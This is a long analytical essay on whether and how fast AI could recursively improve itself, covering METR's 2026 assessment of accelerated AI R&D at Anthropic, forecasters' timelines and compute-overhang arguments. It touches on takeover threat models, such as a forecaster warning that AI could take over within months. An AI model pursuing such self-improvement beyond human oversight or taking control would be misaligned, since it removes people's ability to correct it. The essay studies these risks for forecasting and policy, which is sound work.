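Ord's answer is the generation time, the time one round of the loop takes. Improvement comes in separate rounds, but the standard equation treats it as continuous, as though each tiny gain helped the researchers immediately. If every round takes at least a week, there can be at most 52 rounds in a year. Each round improves the system by a finite amount, however large, so the system can't become infinitely capable by any particular date.

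Growth can run away to infinity only if the time each round of improvement takes shrinks towards zero fast enough. If the first round takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year and so on, the total time, 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + …, has no limit, so only finitely many rounds fit before any given date. If each round instead takes half as long as the last, infinitely many fit into two years. Ord proves that runaway growth requires the rounds' total length to be finite and their total improvement to be unlimited, so even enormous gains in each round can't make up for rounds that shorten too slowly.

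This casts some doubt on the later part of the 17-month example, where the ninth doubling takes only two weeks. If a round still took three months, as training a leading model can, software would have to become about 64 times better in a single round to keep pace. It seems more likely that developers would rely on quicker changes, such as fine-tuning or better scaffolding, or that progress would fall behind the curve. Ord thinks scaffolding improvements, which can take seconds, would soon run out if the model stayed the same.

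Progress can be fast even with a minimum generation time. If each round took a week and made the system 10% better, the system would be about 140 times better after a year. Ord's result is a reason to doubt the most extreme version of an intelligence explosion, but not to expect that people could keep up.

### From human speed to machine speed

Ord thinks a plausible intelligence explosion would go through several phases. At the start people do the research, and capability grows at a steady rate set by human speed. As AI takes over more of the work, each round of research gets shorter and the growth rate climbs. Eventually the rounds can't get any shorter, and growth settles at a steady rate much higher than the first. Finally the system approaches some limit, and progress levels off.

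| Phase | What happens to growth | What sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Human research | Steady | How fast people work and how hard the ideas are |
| Growing automation | Speeds up | How quickly AI takes over and the rounds get shorter |
| Fully automated research | Steady and much faster | The shortest possible round and the gain from each |
| Levelling off | Slows to a stop | Limits of chips, algorithms, data or intelligence itself |

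The human pace matters less with each phase. It sets the speed of the first phase and affects the second, since people still do part of the work and the rounds initially take as long as they did when people ran them. The speed of the third phase depends on the minimum time needed to train and test a system. A slow world and a fast world with the same chips should therefore eventually grow at about the same rate, even if the slow one takes longer to get there. People who dismiss the human pace expect roughly this, but the second phase could last months or years, and it may be the last period in which people can influence the process.

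AI progress in the slow world might not stop at the same level of intelligence, though. Ord lists several limits that could stop progress well short of the best possible intelligence, including the available training data and weaknesses in the AI system that begins the process. These limits could differ between the two worlds, depending on what people had built and collected before the process began rather than on how fast they had worked.

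Ord also describes a simpler possibility, in which AI multiplies the speed of human research by ten and the curve keeps its shape. Each year would then bring ten years' worth of progress, which he considers dangerous enough. The human pace would carry over entirely. If one world had progressed at a sixth of another's speed, a tenfold increase would bring it to only about 1.7 times the faster world's speed before automation. Slow human research would therefore make a very large difference for as long as the process lasted.

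Early measurements might not show which kind of growth is under way. Ord gives the example of capability growing by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. In the standard model, such a rise reaches infinity, but the same figures also fit growth that never does. Regulators would learn more if companies reported how long each round of improvement takes, as Ord suggests, because the most explosive growth requires rounds to get shorter.

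### Acceleration while people still do some of the work

Progress can start to speed up by itself before AI has taken over everything. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* defines a *self-sustaining acceleration* as one in which AI keeps speeding up its own progress without any growth in human labour, compute or other outside inputs. People can still be doing part of the research, as long as nobody needs to add more of them. The condition multiplies three responses:

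returns to research effort × response of research effort to AI capability × response of AI capability to better algorithms > 1

The product of the three responses describes one trip around the loop. If any one of them is weak, the other two have to be stronger to compensate.

The paper puts the first number at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each been growing about threefold a year. It measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score, and this makes the third number about 6.5. The product is then above 1 if the second number is greater than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means that a model scoring one point higher on the index has to increase research effort by more than about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the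 newer model raised its research productivity by more than that.

The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Claude models improved by 16 points from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, to Opus 4.8. In a survey from the same period, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded. According to the paper, the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the true gain was probably lower still. However, the paper also predicts that each point will add more as models improve, since a slightly better coding agent changes a researcher's work much more than a slightly better GPT-2 would have.

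The 15% threshold depends on *r*, which is uncertain. With Ho and Whitfill's central estimate of 1.89 for language models, the threshold falls to about 8%, and a gain of 9% a point would already be enough. With the chess estimate of 0.83, it rises to about 19%. The calculation helps show what companies should measure, but it can't yet show how close any of them is to the threshold.

*Efficiency vs Capability* sets a stricter test. It requires that the computing power AI needs for a task fall fast enough and that AI take over new research tasks fast enough. Neither can make up for the other, because the tasks people still do would slow research down if AI only became more efficient, and a fixed number of chips would have to cover more and more work if it only took over new tasks. The paper finds that AI is probably taking over tasks quickly enough, but that the gains in efficiency are borderline.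 Both conditions hold in 49% of its simulations. The paper warns against reading this as the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the simulations take their inputs from ranges chosen to cover the published evidence.

In that model, people's share of the work shrinks by about 60% each time the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles, but it never reaches zero. The number of human researchers doesn't appear in either condition, so having fewer of them can delay the acceleration but not prevent it. Whitfill and Wu are much more sceptical about the case where extra labour can't make up for scarce experiments. Progress on a fixed stock of compute would then accelerate only if each discovery made the next one easier, and in that case human researchers could have started the acceleration without AI.

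An acceleration can also stop. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls this a growth spurt, and predicts one when AI is much better at improving some parts of model development than others. Suppose a system uses half its computation for each of two necessary processes, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduces the computation needed for that process to zero, the system becomes only twice as efficient. Progress would look explosive while AI was improving that process, then fall back to the speed at which people could improve the other.

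## What has been measured inside AI companies so far

A temporary speedup in AI progress could look the same as the start of a lasting acceleration for a year or more. To tell them apart, outsiders need to know how fast models are improving, how much of the improvement comes from AI, and what still limits progress. Most of the public evidence is about Anthropic and comes from METR, which has tested models from the leading companies for years.

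### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic paid METR nothing but supplied free tokens, which METR mostly used for data analysis. METR published its findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the figures.

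METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast scores had risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose before then.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
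| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The overall judgement covers only well-specified tasks and compares the recent rate of progress with the rate from March 2024 to October 2025. If it is right, Anthropic made about two years' worth of benchmark progress in one year.

METR gives two possible reasons for the lower figure across all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, so part of the apparent acceleration would be measurement error. Or other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, in which case Anthropic's scores may be the better guide. The benchmarks are also becoming saturated (the best models already get most questions right), which makes further progress harder to measure.

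The result depends partly on models the public has never used. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says METR dated each model from the day most employees could use it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the internal models rule out a single jump in progress, with Anthropic's Mythos model, and the old rate otherwise. Someone looking only at public models could still argue for that pattern. Adding the latest internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times.

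METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that things other than AI had probably contributed to the first speed-up in late 2025. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

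AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help. But Chan and Huamani report that Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life", which suggested to METR that this could change soon. So a large speed-up came well before full automation, as Cotra had expected and contrary to the two-phase picture. It also came while people were still doing the work that Lambert and others expect to hold research back.

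### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic was allowed to remove any non-public information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said it wanted to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was still allowed to say that Anthropic had removed information and whether METR's findings depended on it.

The missing material includes important intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details about bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers can therefore partly check the AECI calculation, but they cannot check the claims that AI caused most of the acceleration and that it faces no obvious obstacles. Those two claims matter most for whether human speed still determines how fast AI improves. If experiments were about to become the main constraint, for example, the evidence would probably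 be in the missing details about bottlenecks.

METR's staff saw the evidence, which is much better than having nobody outside the company see it. But they disagreed about some of it, and METR says that much of it could support more than one interpretation. They did not ask for or receive access to the unreleased models. Partway through the work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety and capabilities. METR disclosed that one member of its team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work. It also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

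The public version of Anthropic's August risk report put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold, but Brinsa reports that the private version was less definite. It gave a central estimate of just under 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private version's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

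### Why doubled progress means much faster research

To double the overall rate of progress, AI must more than double the speed of research. Models improve through more training compute and better algorithms, and AI assistance does not by itself add chips. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, compares this to the Manhattan Project, where physicists who thought twice as fast would not have halved the time to an atomic bomb because the project also needed uranium and plutonium.

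In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates the size of the research speed-up in three steps. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

The first step is to separate the contribution of algorithms from that of chips. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year, making two in all. If total progress doubles to four units a year while chips still contribute one, algorithms must contribute three, three times as many as before. If algorithms had originally contributed twice as much as chips, algorithmic progress would now be 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and how much of it AI caused.

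The second step separates researchers' labour from compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour. Making progress 2 to 3 times as fast then takes 4 to 9 times the labour.

The third step accounts for ideas getting harder to find, which happens sooner when research is faster. Cotra thinks the speed-up needed after several months of this is perhaps tenfold, though it could easily be much more or less. A tenfold speed-up would be like every researcher living through ten days for each day outside the company, which would achieve much more than hiring ten times as many people.

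The tenfold figure depends heavily on METR's estimate. The table applies Cotra's first two steps to the whole of METR's range. It assumes that chips and algorithms used to contribute equally and that AI caused 80% of the acceleration.

| Overall progress | Algorithmic progress with AI's help | Research labour needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times as fast | 1.5 times as fast | 2.2 times as much |
| 1.4 times | 1.6 times | 2.7 times |
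| 2 times | 2.6 times | 6.8 times |
| 3 times | 4.2 times | 18 times |

One could therefore estimate that AI makes researchers less than three times as productive, using the figure for all developers and before allowing for harder ideas, or about 20 times as productive, using the top of METR's range. Anthropic staff informally report about 12 times.

The answer also depends on how well labour can replace experiments. If the elasticity were about 0.7, as economists have estimated for manufacturing, the third row would need about 13 times the labour instead of seven. In the strictest version of the compute limit, extra labour adds nothing without more large experiments, so no amount of it would have doubled the pace. If METR is right about the cause, that version was wrong for Anthropic in 2026. Three of the five researchers whom Leibowich and colleagues interviewed in 2024 also look too pessimistic.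 They expected 900 times the labour to make progress no more than about 3.3 times as fast, and Anthropic seems to have got more than halfway there with a small fraction of that labour.

Even so, the friction that Lambert describes, from people and experiments, can cancel most of the benefit of a tenfold research speed-up from AI and still leave overall progress twice as fast as before.

### Whether other measurements agree

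In July, METR (2026) published a calculation based on Anthropic's code. The company's researchers were producing eight times as much of it as before. If coding used to take up half of their time, a standard economic formula raises the eight to the power of one half:

8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

On this estimate, coding agents alone made each researcher about 2.8 times as productive. Other formulas gave different figures, all above 2. The true number would be higher if AI also helped with reading, planning and interpreting results.

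The calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. That is a big assumption, given how little of the extra code in Demirer and colleagues' study led to new releases. If half of Anthropic's new code were padding, the same formula would give a factor of 2.

Surveys of staff are weaker evidence. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that its staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. The sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and earlier METR research had shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed, mainly because of other evidence, that the model posed very little risk of automating research catastrophically. It also criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility of AI greatly accelerating research before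 fully automating it.

Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, raised similar doubts about the earlier claim that Mythos had made Anthropic's staff four times as productive. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, it asks the company to publish the wording of the question and how long people spent answering it. It also asks for precisely defined estimates from senior figures such as Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer. Without the same details, the later reports of a twelvefold speed-up are little more than impressions.

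Controlled trials avoid relying on impressions, but they have become hard to run. METR's trial in early 2025 found that software developers took 19% longer on tasks when they used AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. When METR (2026) repeated the work, the raw results showed some evidence of a speed-up, and participants' comments suggested that AI was helping them more than it had a year earlier. But METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which affected who took part. It also couldn't reliably measure the time spent on a task when developers ran several agents at once. METR called the new data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change.

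These measurements all indicate that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by the middle of 2026, but they differ on whether the factor was closer to three or to twelve. If it was three, the remaining human work probably still slowed research a good deal, as in the Amdahl's law example.

### Where judgement still lags

METR published a broader update on 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The researchers evaluated public models on abilities that matter for AI research and found that these abilities were improving fast and becoming harder to measure. METR usually gives models tasks that people have also completed and rates each task by how long the people took. Its original chart showed that the length of task leading models can complete was growing exponentially. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended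 ones.

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the exponential trend continued on some tasks, but that the models did worse at judgement than at coding. One task was to design new tests of AI systems, which is part of METR's job, and METR's researchers found none of the designs useful. Another was to score philosophical arguments, which the models did worse than people.

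The pattern fits how developers train the models. Reinforcement learning works well for programming and mathematics because a computer can check the answer immediately, but much less well for choosing a research direction, since it may take months to find out whether the choice was good. Sayash Kapoor, who argues that AI is a normal technology, welcomed the new tasks and said he wasn't surprised that models fell short on them.

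This is the best support for the third view, that people go on limiting the pace. Choosing what to test is a large part of research, and models that can't design one useful evaluation are unlikely to run a research programme alone. But the update covered public models, and companies have stronger ones internally. METR's work at Anthropic also suggests that AI without good judgement can still speed research up greatly, as long as people supply the judgement. Linch concludes that AI research must be more like mathematics, with well-defined problems, than like running a business. If so, less of the work depends on what AI does badly than Lambert supposes.

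### Anthropic's own threshold

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's safety policy, as Cotra describes it, defines a level of "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". The company reaches this level when it sees, or expects to see, overall capabilities improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. Automated research, rather than growth in compute or other inputs, must also be a plausible cause.

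In early November the company wrote in a filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November it said it had met the threshold, basing this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

Cotra thinks METR's findings show that the company had already crossed the threshold on observed progress. The disagreement may come partly from the baseline. METR compared the past year with an average over March 2024 to October 2025, whereas the policy uses the fastest sustained rate before AI mattered. If progress was unusually quick during some earlier period, the past year's pace could be twice METR's baseline but less than twice the policy's. The estimate is so close to 2 that the choice of baseline could change whether it meets the threshold.

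A threshold based on expected acceleration leaves more time to prepare than one that requires proof, because a company can tighten security or delay a model before the faster systems exist. But outsiders cannot check an expectation, so the company largely decides when the threshold applies.

People outside AI companies also hear about this progress late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published the review 113 days after that date. If Anthropic were working at twice its earlier pace, it would have made as much progress in that time as it previously made in more than seven months.

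### Reasons to expect the acceleration to fade

Ramez Naam, a science fiction writer and technology forecaster, accepts that AI helps to improve AI but doubts that the process can sustain itself. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he estimates that the feedback would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, and stronger still to run away.

Naam bases the figure on an economic model of the loop and on data about the returns companies get from increasing resources. He argues that real AI research is harder than the benchmarks suggest and that impressive test results lead to much smaller gains in practice. Ideas also get harder to find. Keeping up the present pace already takes exponentially more resources, he argues, so companies may need better AI just to avoid slowing down.

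The condition in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* requires research effort to rise by about 15% for each point on the capabilities index. The gain that Anthropic's staff reported works out to about 9% a point, so the loop is about 1.7 times too weak. If the loop were 5 to 10 times too weak and everything else in the calculation stayed the same, the gain would be only 1.5% to 3% a point, and AI would have made research only 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive over the 16 points from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.8. That is hard to reconcile with even the lower estimates from Anthropic's code.

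Naam could still be right if another part of the loop is weak. With a gain of 9% a point, the loop would be 5 to 10 times too weak if *r*, the returns to research effort, were between about 0.17 and 0.34. Most published estimates are well above that range, but Ho and Whitfill think their own should fall by two-thirds if compute for experiments stays fixed, which would lower their estimate for computer chess to about 0.28. Naam's estimate is therefore plausible for a company limited to its existing chips, but it looks too pessimistic for one whose compute is still growing quickly, as Anthropic's is.

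One of Naam's arguments in September, before METR's assessment, was that nobody could see signs of runaway acceleration. The November figures weaken that argument, though a single doubling doesn't amount to runaway acceleration. He acknowledged that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same. He also expects AI to improve incredibly fast compared with almost any other technology.

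Evidence from the rest of the industry is mixed. To test whether AI capabilities had accelerated, Epoch AI fitted several curves to past data and checked which best predicted results left out of the fit. Three of its four measures, including its capabilities index and METR's task lengths, showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch attributes to reasoning models. As of August 2026, however, its index showed no further acceleration.

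Reasoning models came from a new training method that people developed, so capabilities can accelerate for reasons that have little to do with AI automating research. An index alone isn't enough to tell whether such automation caused a speed-up. The lack of a further speed-up in August doesn't contradict METR, since Epoch's index covers models from many companies and can't include those that a company keeps to itself. But the lack of a speed-up does suggest that whatever was happening at Anthropic was less visible elsewhere, which is consistent with METR's lower figure of 1.4 for all developers.

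### How forecasters responded

*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts how METR's assessment led several well-known forecasters to bring their dates forward. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, shortened its timelines dramatically. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Paul Christiano, who had long expected a gradual takeoff, said that AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months and called for a pause until alignment and security are much better.

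Mowshowitz thinks some of these people overreacted, and that others were catching up with what the companies had been saying for months. He puts the chance of an AI system that can take over AI research in 2027 at somewhat below 50%. The size of the effect did surprise people who follow the subject closely. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

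These revisions were all prompted by the same assessment, so they add little independent evidence. If the AECI figures turned out to be misleading, most of the forecasts would shift back toward their earlier values.

Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasting, instead extrapolated Anthropic's own figures for the share of its research that AI leads. He projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might come close to fully automating it by the end of that year. Even a straight line through the two published figures, 1% in March and 26% in August, reaches 100% in November 2027. But two data points can't show whether the last tasks will take as long to automate as the first, and METR's results on judgement suggest they will take longer.

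The forecasts depend only partly on runaway feedback. Linch reports that even if the doubling was a single jump and the pace rose no further, reasonable extrapolations could still put superhuman AI as early as 2028 or 2029. Further acceleration would make 2027 more plausible. A year or two matters a lot to a government that needs to pass a law, but both cases leave much less time than the 30-year approach in the earlier example.

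### Measurements that would separate the views

The pace of progress in 2027 should be more informative than the doubling was. Cotra points out that AI's help must keep growing just to maintain the new pace, because faster research reaches the harder ideas sooner. If that help stopped growing, progress would slow towards its old rate. If the pace stayed doubled, AI's help would be growing just fast enough to offset the added difficulty. If the pace rose to three or four times the old rate without faster growth in compute, the feedback loop of AI improving AI would be starting to sustain itself, which would greatly strengthen the case that human speed is unimportant after the handover.

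Companies could also record what each research project waits for, and for how long. Suppose a project takes 20 days, with 12 spent waiting for someone to choose the next experiment, six for experiments to run and two for agents to finish their work. If people worked twice as fast, the project would take 14 days, while doubling the agents' speed would only cut it to 19. If the project instead spent the 12 days waiting for experiments to run, human speed would matter much less, and a shortage of chips would still slow research after it was fully automated. METR's redacted material on bottlenecks may already contain records like these.

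A company could measure AI's contribution directly by giving some teams last year's model for a month and comparing their results with those of similar teams using the newest one. Because an employer can assign people to groups, this would avoid the problem of who volunteers, which spoiled METR's repeat of its developer trial. The main obstacle is probably that some of the company's best researchers would work more slowly for a month. The comparison would also tend to understate the effect, because teams with the older model would benefit from discoveries the other teams shared.

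Anthropic keeps such results secret because they could help competitors. That reason gets weaker as methods become outdated, so the company could publish the redacted measurements after a delay. With progress at twice the old pace, though, a six-month delay would leave the public as far behind as a one-year delay would have before.

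## Whether a slower approach leads to a bigger jump

None of these measurements can show what would have happened if equally capable AI had arrived several years later, when companies would have owned far more chips. The main objection to valuing slowness for its own sake is that delay can create an *overhang*, a stock of chips, data or ideas that a new AI method could exploit at once. While people search for a missing method, factories keep making chips and companies keep collecting data. Whoever finds the method can apply it to everything that has accumulated, so years of slow progress could end in a very fast jump.

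### Four years of extra chips

If the compute a company can use triples each year and people take four extra years to find the missing method, the company will have 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 times as much compute at the crossover as it would have had without the delay. The figure is 16 if compute doubles each year and 256 if it quadruples.

How much this speeds up the takeoff depends on what the chips are used for. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. If all the extra compute went into experiments, software would improve about seven times as fast. If it also ran 81 times as many automated researchers, the formula implies that software would improve 81 times as fast, which is surely too high because many of the researchers would duplicate each other's work. Under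 these two estimates, a takeoff that needed two years on the original chips would last between nine days and a little over three months.

The slow world would still finish later. A world without the delay would also have 81 times as many chips by the fourth year, and it would have spent those four years using the new method. In the example, people gain 48 months before the crossover and lose 21 to 24 months after it.

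Software improvements can also add to the overhang, if the new method can use them. Epoch AI estimates in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that developers need about six times less training compute each year to reach the same capability. Over four years, that is a factor of 6⁴, or 1,296. The estimate doesn't include growth in the number of chips, so the two factors multiply. With 81 times as many chips, the company would have the equivalent of about 105,000 times as much compute.

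Developers made those improvements for language models, so a very different method might benefit from hardly any of them, and the figure would stay near 81. The size of the overhang therefore depends more on how closely the new method resembles the old one than on the exact growth rate of chips. But a method that can reuse nearly all the existing software is probably a modest change, which developers are more likely to reach in small steps than in one jump.

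### One missing insight

Bostrom described the classic case in 2014. Researchers might have everything they need for human-level AI except one insight, which takes them years to find. Once someone finds it, AI could go from below human level to far above it almost immediately. *Superintelligence 6* describes a related way that progress could surprise people. Suppose a system always uses whichever of two methods works better. If the weaker method is improving quickly, the system's performance won't show it until that method overtakes the stronger one. From then on, the whole system improves at the faster rate.

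It seems implausible, though, that only one insight is missing. AI has advanced fairly steadily for decades through many separate ideas, and human intelligence appears to involve many abilities that no single idea would supply. A reader commenting on the guide adds that one could make the same argument about any research project, yet the last insight rarely has such a large effect.

It is also unclear why the chips would sit unused, since a team with a promising method would normally run it on as much hardware as it could get, well before the method reached human level. Another reader replies that a system may be unable to use extra resources until it passes some threshold, just as a system that can't read gains nothing from a library. But the reader concedes that someone would then have to explain why the ability to use them appears so suddenly.

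These replies are convincing when a method improves gradually, as language models did while developers added chips at each stage, but less so when a method does nothing impressive until it is nearly finished. Few companies would give billions of dollars' worth of chips to a method that does worse than language models on every test, so chips could build up in the meantime even if every company acted sensibly.

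### A method that hardly needs the chips

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes expects a method of that kind. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that large language models will never become superintelligent, but that a different kind of AI, which learns more like the human brain, eventually will. He guesses that a single gaming graphics card could train and run a human-level system of this kind. Once the method did anything impressive, he thinks reaching superintelligence would take between zero and 30 person-years of research, and at most two calendar years. In the scenario *AI 2027*, the same progress takes millions of person-years of research.

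Byrnes bases this on the brain. Humans invented farming, science and rockets with one brain design, which fits into a fairly small genome and wasn't redesigned for each task. Language models get much of their ability by imitating human writing, which makes them useful early but helps them less in going beyond what people already know. Byrnes compares brain-like AI to AlphaZero, a game-playing program that learned from scratch. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled human takes a lot of work, but making it far better than any human takes little more. Researchers who got stuck could also draw on about 100,000 papers about how the brain works, which he calls a "neuroscience overhang".

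In this scenario, the takeoff is sharp even without recursive self-improvement, because little research remains to be done. Multiplying the number of chips by 81 over another four years would also hardly matter. Byrnes expects that enough chips will already exist to run hundreds of millions of human-level systems, so the overhang would be enormous either way. He would still prefer this kind of AI to come later, because alignment research is nowhere near ready. One can therefore expect a very big jump and still want a delay, as long as waiting doesn't make the jump much bigger and people use the time.

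Byrnes doubts that anyone could cause much of a delay. He thinks the work that matters is researchers testing small models and publishing the results, which governments would find very hard to regulate. Campaigns against language models might even help researchers who want to replace those models with something more powerful.

Some people object that somebody would already have found such a profitable method. Byrnes replies that simple ideas sometimes come late, such as putting wheels on suitcases. A stronger objection is that a method which will eventually run on one graphics card should work earlier, though less efficiently, on a large cluster. A company with 100,000 chips could run a version that wasted almost all of their computing power, and that version might automate much of AI research well before the efficient one existed. Byrnes answers that takeoff would be gradual only if some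 bottleneck let the method do impressive things but kept it short of superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of work, and he can't see what that bottleneck would be.

Part of his argument was that language models would remain research tools like search engines and programming libraries, but by August 2026 Claude was leading about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development. Language models could still fall short of superintelligence, but they seem likely to speed up the search for a new method, which would then probably arrive in a world that AI had already changed a good deal.

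### Altman's case for short timelines

In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, gave the compute overhang as a reason to prefer that AI arrive sooner. *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, a discussion on LessWrong, quotes his view that the safest combination is short timelines and a slow takeoff. He thought short timelines would make coordination easier, and would make a slow takeoff more likely by leaving less of an overhang. A slow takeoff would give people more time to solve safety problems by experiment, and society more time to adapt.

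A long timeline with an equally slow takeoff would still be better than a short one, since people would have the same time during the takeoff and more before it. Altman argues that the world is unlikely to get both, because chips accumulate in the meantime. Hurrying is also a gamble, since a company can shorten the timeline but can't choose a slow takeoff. If the takeoff turned out to be fast for some other reason, people would have lost the earlier years for nothing.

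One participant was puzzled by the claim about compute. If AGI arrived within a few years, companies would still be far from the largest training runs they could afford, so they could scale it up quickly. The participant also distinguished two ways for AGI to take ten years. People might work on it throughout and need all ten, or they might stop for ten years and then finish almost immediately. Stopping creates a much larger overhang of chips, because developers who keep working can use new chips as they arrive.

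Altman had given scarce chips as a reason to move early, but another participant points out that he later sought money to manufacture more AI chips. Making more chips needn't cause an overhang if methods keep up with them, but it does weaken the reason for hurrying. Others thought the release of ChatGPT had intensified competition, which would make coordination harder. Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* compares OpenAI's position to that of an oil company that promises to handle climate change superbly someday while carrying on as usual.

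OpenAI's 2023 statement *Planning for AGI and beyond* suggests that the most advanced developers might at some point agree to limit how fast they increase the compute used for new models. By November 2026, the company's chief scientist wanted a firmer agreement. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposed common limits that developers would not cross until they had better ways to understand and monitor AI. The limits would be based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before its later training, for which he published OpenAI's figures.

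OpenAI's early start did not keep its progress slow and even. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that pretraining loss had fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025. This is only one measure, and faster progress before AI takes over the research isn't the same as a fast takeoff.

### Algorithms as well as chips

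Chips may also account for less of the jump than the overhang argument suggests. Kaplan argues in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to the recent growth in AI capabilities. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), and some of them advanced the frontier. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

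If software makes training six times as efficient each year, as Epoch AI estimates, an 81-fold increase in chips is worth roughly two and a half years of software progress. That is a large jump if it happens in a month, but it is less progress than people would normally have made during the four-year delay.

This weakens the case against slowing work on algorithms while chips accumulate. It is less reassuring about a slowdown that covers only chips, because researchers could keep improving algorithms.

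### What each kind of delay leaves behind

The earlier comparison of slow worlds assumed that they all had the same number of chips when AI took over the research. In practice, the number of chips and what else has accumulated by then depend on why a world was slow.

| Why progress is slow | What piles up | What happens when the delay ends |
|---|---|---|
| People haven't found the right method | Chips, data and software made for other methods | A big jump if the method works well as soon as people find it |
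| Chips are scarce | Ideas that nobody has tried at full scale | Progress speeds up as factories deliver chips |
| A law limits the compute used to improve AI | Chips, and ideas tested only in small experiments | The jump depends on how abruptly the law is relaxed |
| A law limits how many chips companies can make | Ideas that nobody has tried at full scale | Progress speeds up as factories expand |

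A shortage of chips may not lead to a large stock of finished but unused ideas. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) use a model in which spending on compute also produces better algorithms, so slower growth in chips would slow algorithmic progress too.

Some of the ideas that did accumulate during a chip shortage could be worth more than they seemed. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a technique that makes small training runs only 1.1 times as efficient but makes runs 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. Researchers might dismiss such a technique during the shortage, though it would become valuable once they had more chips. But chip factories take years to build, so these gains would probably arrive gradually.

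With regulation, the size of the jump depends a lot on what the law covers. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want to restrict the compute that companies use to make AI more capable, but not the compute they use for safety research and serving customers. Companies would keep all their chips, so they could switch them to capability research if the law were abolished. If the law had held compute for capability research at its starting level for four years while the total grew threefold a year, abolishing it could release an 81-fold increase at once. If it had instead allowed a tenth of whatever compute the company had, the increase would be tenfold.

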